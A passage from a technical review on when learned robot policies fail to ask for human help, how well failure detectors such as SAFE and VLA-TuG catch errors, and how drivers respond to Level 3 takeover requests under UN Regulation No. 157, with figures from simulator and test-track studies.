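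Risk estimates have a different weakness. ThriftyDAgger's is reliable only near its training data, so Hoque and colleagues rely on the novelty test elsewhere. At the bend with the trees, the novelty test doesn't flag the state because the copies agree. Whether the robot asks then depends on a risk estimate for a kind of state the network was never trained on, and that estimate may be low.

A policy can also act badly in familiar states. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that a low value of their uncertainty score doesn't establish competence.

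Finally, the observation may lack the fact that would show the robot needs help. If two situations produce the same sensor readings, any gate that uses only those readings will call the expert in both or in neither. Even when the sensors do record the fact, other inputs can obscure it. When Keller and colleagues shifted the robot's reported gripper position by 3 centimetres, three scores for the whole policy separated the false readings from normal ones with a ranking accuracy of only 50% to 62%. A separate score for the robot's own state detected the shift every time.

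An expert with the same restricted view as the robot may do no better. In another of their tests, an object blocked 75% of the target in the main camera image, and a stronger policy acted as the expert. The stronger policy succeeded 9 percentage points less often than the policy that would have asked it to take over.

### Counting failures when help is available

The most direct evidence of missed requests is the intervention-aided success rate, the share of trials completed when the gate may call the expert. Hoque and colleagues measured it in 20 trials per method on the simulated task of threading a ring over a peg.

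| Method | Successes without help, of 100 | Successes with help available, of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 |
| HG-DAgger, human watching | 57 | 20 |

LazyDAgger's policy succeeded 48% of the time alone and 55% with a person on call, so the help made little difference. The robot averaged 1.7 requests per successful trial, but it evidently didn't ask when it most needed to. SafeDAgger had a much worse policy and did far better with help, though it made four requests per successful trial. When a gate calls the expert that often, it can miss individual mistakes and the ring can still end up on the peg.

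A failed trial doesn't prove that the gate missed something, because the request may have come too late or the person may have run out of time. But the person watching under HG-DAgger rescued every trial that needed it, which suggests that most failures on this task are recoverable if help arrives in time.

ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 trials, but its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, since a system that fails one trial in seven would still complete 20 in a row about 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 trials without a failure. The full method was clearly better than LazyDAgger and the version without novelty, but its lead over SafeDAgger and the version without risk could easily be due to chance. On the real cable-routing task, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both completed 15 of 15 trials with help available.

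Li and colleagues' real-robot results allow a similar count. Their paper doesn't report how many of the final policies' failures the gate flagged while an annotator still judged them recoverable, but this can be calculated from their figures for return on human effort and the unaided success rates.

| Gate | Failures without help, of 80 attempts | Flagged in time | Missed or flagged too late |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
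| Reward-DAgger | 29 | 27 | 2 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 38 | 30 | 8 |
| Diff-DAgger | 36 | 18 or 21 | 18 or 15 |

In Diff-DAgger's published figures, the policy did worst at putting a marker into a cup. It failed 12 of 20 attempts, and the gate sent no request in nine of them. The difference between Reward-DAgger and Diff-DAgger is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between Reward-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger could be due to chance.

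### How many failures do newer detectors miss?

The better detectors miss relatively few failures under conditions similar to those they were calibrated on. Römer and colleagues report that FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the observation is unfamiliar and the actions are scattered, predicted 91% of failures. Raising an alarm when either condition is met catches more failures, and sooner, but also interrupts many more successful attempts.

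A monitor can detect most failures and still raise its alarms late. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, but typically 10 steps after the failure had begun. On a physical robot, its ranking accuracy was only 70% on one task and 60% on another. The paper attributes this to the recordings. In simulation, failed attempts ran until time was up, so about 65% of their frames showed a failure that had already started. The operator of the real robot stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in those attempts did. A monitor trained mainly on frames from after a failure has started is of little use for preventing failures.

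Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm only if it comes by the time the failure becomes apparent. The table gives the share of failures flagged in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. VLA-TuG is their detector, and the SAFE results are for the version that keeps a memory from step to step.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
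|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LIBERO, π0.5 policy | 75% | 48% | 76% | 35% |
| LIBERO, GR00T policy | 71% | 47% | 74% | 51% |
| New kinds of skill, simulated | 68% | 39% | 63% | 30% |
| Real robot | 48% | 26% | 45% | 25% |

On new tasks, both detectors missed about half or more of the failures or flagged them too late. Random alarms would score about 20% at best, so the real-robot results on new tasks are only slightly better than guessing. A vision-language model labeled the failure times, and some labels may be off by a second or two, but this can hardly explain the drop from familiar tasks to new ones.

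Changes of scene cause similar problems. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on a real robot with clutter, new objects and different lighting. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With the π0 policy, SAFE averaged 0.41 over a range of alarm thresholds, while declaring every attempt a failure would have scored 0.73. Since more than half the attempts failed, this low score suggests SAFE missed most of the failures. With a second policy, SAFE scored 0.75, about the same as always predicting failure.

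Most of these detectors set their threshold from successful attempts alone, which can limit false alarms but not missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrate on failures, and accept a threshold only if a statistical test supports their targets for both false alarms and missed failures. To certify that at least half of all failures get a timely alarm, for example, their test would require the detector to catch 65 of 100 calibration failures. In 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target, no threshold passed. It is useful to know before deployment that a detector isn't good enough, but somebody has to collect the failures first. The guarantee doesn't apply to new tasks, where 57% to 90% of the certified runs met the target for timely alarms.

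### Why retraining can leave the error in place

ThriftyDAgger stores steps under expert control in one dataset and steps under robot control in another, and it retrains the policy only on the expert data. If the robot makes a mistake without asking for help, the correct action for that state never enters the policy's training data.

Suppose a car goes wrong at each of two junctions in 30% of drives. The gate always fires at the first and never at the second, so 100 drives produce 100 new interventions at the first junction and none at the second. Retraining should reduce the errors at the first junction, and the car will then ask for help less often. At the second, it may still go wrong in 30% of drives after five rounds of retraining. Somebody who watches only the falling number of requests would conclude that the car is nearly ready.

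Labels from similar places may happen to correct the robot's behaviour at the second junction, or retraining may make it worse. ThriftyDAgger may also catch some of these errors, because its risk network learns from the robot's own steps. If the mistake makes the whole task fail, the estimated chance of success from that state should fall, and the gate may call the expert next time. This doesn't work for mistakes that still let the robot complete the task, such as scraping a gatepost. Hoque and colleagues report overall success rates, not the outcomes of individual errors, so their results don't show how often errors persist in this way.

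### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a random audit, in which the expert labels some states chosen regardless of the gate's signal, as in ASkDAgger. Audits are better for estimating how common confident errors are than for correcting them, because they are an inefficient way to find rare errors. If 0.5% of a robot's decisions are confident errors, 100 random labels have a 61% chance of including none of them, and the expert would have to label about 600 states to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

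In Keller and colleagues' experiments, after 75 requests for demonstrations, a policy succeeded 54.7% of the time when the demonstrations were chosen randomly and 62% to 66% when they were chosen by an uncertainty score. Many of the random requests were for demonstrations the policy already had, which probably explains part of the gap. These were complete demonstrations chosen before the robot moved, so the results are only a rough guide to audits during a task.

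There is better evidence for letting the teacher intervene unasked, in addition to letting the robot ask for help. In Chernova and Veloso's highway simulation, the teacher's unprompted corrections eliminated the last collisions. But the teacher has to keep watching. A compromise would be to watch closely only after the task, site or policy changes, when detectors are least reliable.

Another option is a monitor that doesn't depend on the policy. Reward-DAgger's reward model learned from different data, so it should be less likely to make the same mistakes as the policy. It missed or was late to flag only two of 29 failures, the best result in the comparison above. However, three of the four tasks closely resembled examples in the reward model's training data. The reward model also relies on camera images, so both it and the policy can fail when the cameras don't capture a relevant fact.

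Combining signals helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of failures and raise false alarms in 5% of successful attempts. If their errors are independent and either can call the expert, together they miss 4% of failures, but false alarms rise to nearly 10%. If the same hidden fact causes all the misses, together they still miss 20%. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a check of the policy's internal features with a check of the consistency between its successive actions. The feature check did better than the consistency check when a robot kept retrying the same action or fell back on a default one, and only the combination was reliable across tasks. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), an action-consistency check caught 99% of erratic failures in a box-closing task. Adding a vision-language model raised this to 100%, but false alarms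 rose to 13%.

Detectors can also be trained on the conditions they are likely to encounter. Rajaprakash and colleagues added attempts with distracting objects and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. Its F1 score with π0 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, still below the 0.73 for always predicting failure. The method requires anticipating every kind of disturbance and collecting new robot attempts for each.

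To get earlier alarms, Podolinsky and colleagues trained VLA-TuG only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure became apparent. It did about as well as SAFE on tasks similar to the training ones, but its timely-alarm score was 30% higher on new kinds of skill (39.0 versus 30.1). They also showed a few cases in which correcting the robot after an alarm led to success, but did not measure how often this works.

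A world model could warn the robot before it acts. Li and colleagues only propose adding one to Reward-DAgger. Yuan and colleagues have tested one for checking whole plans, but it had trouble predicting precise contact. A world model can also make confident but wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations, and checking several predicted futures adds computation to every decision.

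## How well do drivers respond when a car asks them to take over?

Most of the experts in the preceding experiments knew that a robot might soon ask them to take over, and had a keyboard or joystick at hand. A driver on a motorway may have been watching a film for half an hour when the car asks for help, and may have only a few seconds to respond.

SAE, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway, and the driver may look away. When the car meets a situation outside those conditions, it sends a takeover request. The driver has to take control within a limited period, which *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*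 (2025) calls the time budget.

A Level 3 car hands over control much as a robot-gated method does, but the driver is usually a fallback rather than a teacher. Manufacturers may collect recordings from customers' cars, but the Level 3 procedure does not turn the driver's steering into labels or retrain the policy. The car may therefore make the same request at the same place again, even if the driver handled the first takeover well.

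### From request to standstill

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the approval rules for cars that keep their lane without supervision. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The first version took effect in January 2021 and limited the lane-keeping systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

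The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. The sequence is:

1. The car detects a reason to hand over. If it knows in advance that its permitted conditions will end, for example at a motorway exit, it has to ask early enough that it could still stop beforehand without the driver's help. For surprises such as roadworks or a sudden downpour, it asks as soon as it detects the problem.
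2. The car displays a warning, together with a sound or vibration. It also suspends any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else, as UNECE explains in an earlier amendment.
3. If the driver doesn't respond, the warning becomes more intense after 4 seconds at the latest.
4. If there is still no response, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

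The car has to keep driving during those 10 seconds. It may begin to stop sooner after a severe failure, and it has to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. Many of the experiments below are harsher, because the simulated car asks the driver to take over and then does nothing to avoid the obstacle ahead.

### What a few seconds mean in metres

The table shows how far a car travels at a constant speed, except in the last row, which adds the distance needed to stop.

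| Time | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 second | 17 m | 36 m |
| 3 seconds | 50 m | 108 m |
| 5 seconds | 83 m | 181 m |
| 7 seconds | 117 m | 253 m |
| 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| 10 seconds, then braking at 4 m/s² | 201 m | 524 m |

A car travelling at 130 km/h would have to identify a blocked lane from more than half a kilometre away for the whole takeover sequence to finish before the car got there. At that speed, the car has to handle most sudden obstacles without the driver. Takeover requests are more useful for problems that a map or weather report can reveal early.

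SafeDAgger's one-second prediction would give a driver 17 metres to take over at 60 km/h, which the experiments show is too little for most people. A learned gate would have to predict trouble perhaps ten seconds ahead, and what happens in that time depends heavily on what other drivers do.

### Rough manoeuvres after short warnings

Many later studies borrowed their definition of a takeover from an experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013). They put 32 BMW employees in a motion-based driving simulator, where the simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h along a three-lane motorway. The participants worked on a visual task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal an accident blocking the lane, though the middle lane was free, and a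 tone signalled the participant to take over. Half had 5 seconds before reaching the accident and half had 7.

Another 17 employees drove the same route manually, without a warning tone. The table leaves out participants whom Gold and colleagues excluded, such as those who noticed the accident too early. A deliberate response means turning the wheel by at least 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal at least 10% of the way.

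| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | Manual, 5 s | Manual, 7 s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drivers | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | – | – |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | – | – |
| Average peak acceleration | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given 7 seconds to take over waited about one second longer before braking than drivers given 5 seconds. A driver who braked at the average time in the 5-second group had 98 metres left and would have had to decelerate at 5.7 m/s² to stop. In the 7-second group, the figures were 130 metres and 4.3 m/s².

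The drivers controlled the car poorly even when they responded quickly. Three people in the 5-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers who changed lanes didn't look over their shoulder, so they could have hit a car in the blind spot.

Manual drivers produced much lower accelerations, partly because they responded sooner and had more time left. But the automated 7-second group made rougher manoeuvres than the manual 5-second group, despite having slightly more time left after responding. Gold and colleagues conclude that two extra seconds didn't fully make up for having to work out what was happening on the road. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because the manual 5-second group had only five drivers. The difference in acceleration between the two automated groups could easily be due to chance.

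### Why the average is a poor guide

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different experimental conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers with more time tend to use it to check their mirrors and adjust their seat, so a long takeover time doesn't necessarily mean they couldn't have taken over sooner.

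Drivers on the road may well take longer than the 2.72-second average. In the studies that tested people twice, they took over about one second faster the second time, and 92 of the 129 studies tested each participant under more than one condition. A private driver may go weeks between requests and so get less practice. The averages also leave out people who never responded, and only five of the studies used a real car.

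In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is urgent. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system, then took over when the simulator asked. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Reading made their responses slower and more variable. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite a finding that the median response takes 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure.

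Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all drivers take over within 3 seconds, one in six needs more than 5, and the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution. The average is then 3.4 seconds, but a time budget of that length would be too short for 40% of drivers, and even 10 seconds would be too short for nearly 1%.

Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82. They warn that accidents may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis can't establish a safe time budget. Earlier reviews had suggested that a fully distracted driver needed at least 7 seconds and that 10 was adequate. The regulation's 10-second wait fits those suggestions, but they were based on just 11 and 17 studies.

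A car can also ask too early. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, then worsen once it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who sees nothing wrong may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. For example, the car might ask 9 seconds in advance if the driver is likely to need 6. They describe the pattern only qualitatively, so it doesn't show how large the buffer should be. A wrong prediction would also be most dangerous for the slowest drivers.

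### Phones, closed eyes and traffic

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of each change better than comparing results across studies. The table shows how much each change added to the average takeover time.

| Change | Difference |
|---|---:|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without a task* | +1.19 s |
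| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Adding sound to a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

A phone slows the driver mainly because putting it down and moving the arms to the wheel takes longer than noticing the request. In a statistical model that adjusted for other differences between the studies, a handheld device added only 0.56 seconds, so the exact size of the delay is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks where takeovers may be urgent, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option. Suspending the built-in screen under Regulation No. 157 stops drivers from watching films on it, but not from using a phone or reading a paperback.

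Drowsiness is harder to study. Few experiments had drivers close their eyes, and those who did weren't necessarily asleep. Most studies didn't record how drowsy the participants were. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, an inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can also come from long, monotonous monitoring. Either can make it harder for drivers to understand the situation after a takeover request. Because a sleeping driver can't take over, Regulation No. 157 requires the car to check that the driver is present and able to respond.

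Studies disagree on how traffic affects takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over more slowly when other vehicles were nearby, probably because they had more to check first. But *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that takeover time fell by 10.8% with each step up in traffic volume. Drivers may treat a crowded road as more urgent. A faster response isn't necessarily better, since a driver who swerves without checking the next lane also has a short takeover time.

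### Touching the wheel and controlling the car

Some studies measure response time until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, and others until the driver first steers or brakes deliberately. Liang and colleagues use the second definition. They note that the time drivers need to get into position changes little between scenarios, which suggests that reaching for the wheel is closer to a reflex. Both measurements end before it is clear whether the driver's manoeuvre was a good one.

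Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, tested both stages in a real car. Their participants, all Volvo employees, believed that the car was driving itself on a test track in Sweden, but a person in the back seat was driving it with a second steering wheel that they couldn't see. HG-DAgger's test car also had an extra wheel, which the expert used to take over from the learner.

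After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead pulled aside to reveal a stationary balloon car about 3 seconds away. Seventeen participants had received a takeover request 9 seconds before reaching the balloon car, and 16 had received one 18 seconds before. Another 15 had used adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but leaves steering to the driver. To take over from the automated system, participants had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds, so that an accidental touch of the wheel wouldn't switch it off.

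All 48 participants avoided the balloon car. The early-request and late-request groups took similar times to look up, stop what they were doing, grasp the wheel and switch off the automation, but the early-request group braked sooner, often before the vehicle ahead had moved aside. The cruise-control group responded slightly sooner than the late-request group.

Pipkorn and colleagues think that much of the bad driving in simulator studies comes from requests that arrive at the same time as the danger, so that drivers spend the most critical seconds getting ready. In their own test, even the late request came 6 seconds before the danger appeared, and by then most drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. This needn't contradict Gold and colleagues' finding about awareness, since those 6 seconds also gave drivers time to look around.

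The design may exaggerate the benefit of the early request. The balloon car was visible from about 11 to 8 seconds before the participants reached it. The early group had usually taken over by then and could have spotted it, while the late group got its request only about a second before the car went out of view. None of the 33 drivers who took over from automation crashed, which is encouraging, but a true crash rate of up to about 9% would be consistent with that result. All of them also knew that a request could come at any time.

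There is much less evidence from ordinary roads. Liang and colleagues cite a study of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the research literature. The drivers were probably trained testers who were watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a customer reading a newspaper would take over.

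### When the car sends no request

A car can also leave its lane or drive at an obstacle without asking the driver to take over, just as a learner can make a confident error without asking the expert for help. Pipkorn and colleagues based their test on an earlier one by Victor and colleagues (2018), in which drivers supervised a nearly perfect Level 2 system for 30 minutes. When the same kind of obstacle appeared, the car gave no warning and did nothing, and about a third of the drivers crashed. Those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, so they realised too late, or not at all, that they had to.

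The difference between a third of drivers crashing and none of 33 is far too large to be due to chance. The request alone can't explain it, because the cruise-control drivers got no request and didn't crash either. They had been steering the whole time and knew that avoiding obstacles was their job. Watching a system do everything well for half an hour seems to prepare drivers less well than either driving or receiving a clear request to drive.

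A request can also come too late to make much difference. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests of two real cars in situations that their lane keeping couldn't handle. On average, one sent its request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. At 60 km/h, the cars would travel 8 or 9 metres in that time. A driver who relied on the request would almost certainly react too late.

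These were Level 2 cars, so their drivers were supposed to be watching the road. At Level 3, the driver is allowed to look away, so if the car doesn't detect a failure, it has no fallback. The 10-second sequence helps only after the car detects a problem. The regulation therefore depends on thorough testing of the car's detection, and a driver who responds quickly can't make up for poor detection.

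### Cars with Level 3, and their withdrawal

Honda was the first to supply customers with a Level 3 system. In March 2021 it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan that could drive themselves in slow motorway traffic. Mercedes-Benz met the international requirements for Level 3 in December 2021 and offered its Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. It worked at up to 60 km/h at first, and later up to 95 km/h.

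In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (Jacobs, *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*). Customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year. In 2024, BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, priced at 6,000 euros (DonanımHaber, *Mercedes’in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor*).

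Both companies dropped these systems from their updated flagship models in 2026. Mercedes-Benz cited weak demand and high production costs, and its chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, later admitted that Drive Pilot had come too early. BMW cited the cost of development and of meeting regulations, according to Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*. Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (November 2026) reports that the updated 7 Series still had no Level 3 system because of weak demand, although BMW was continuing development. Stellantis announced a Level 3 system in February 2025 but shelved it before it reached customers, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

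The companies didn't cite drivers' responses to takeover requests as a reason for the withdrawals, so the withdrawals aren't evidence that people responded badly. A system that works only in motorway queues gives its owner few chances to look away, and the manufacturer takes on more legal responsibility while the system is driving. Mercedes-Benz says it is working on a version for speeds of up to 130 km/h, but has given no launch date.

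China has cautiously moved in the other direction. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 cars, from Changan and Arcfox. They could operate only on designated roads, at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and 80 km/h in Beijing.

In Europe, the replacements are more capable Level 2 systems. BMW's can steer hands-free at up to 130 km/h, and Mercedes-Benz's also handles city junctions, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. This is a return to what is called human gating in robotics, because drivers have to notice for themselves when the car is making a mistake. The drivers in Victor and colleagues' test often failed to do this.

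Level 3 cars approved under Regulation No. 157 must record their transition demands, so manufacturers should know how often customers respond and how often the car has to stop by itself. They don't appear to have published these figures. The experiments can't replace them, because dangerous failures to respond may be very rare. Even if all 4,556 participants in Zhang and colleagues' analysis had responded safely to one request each, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,500.
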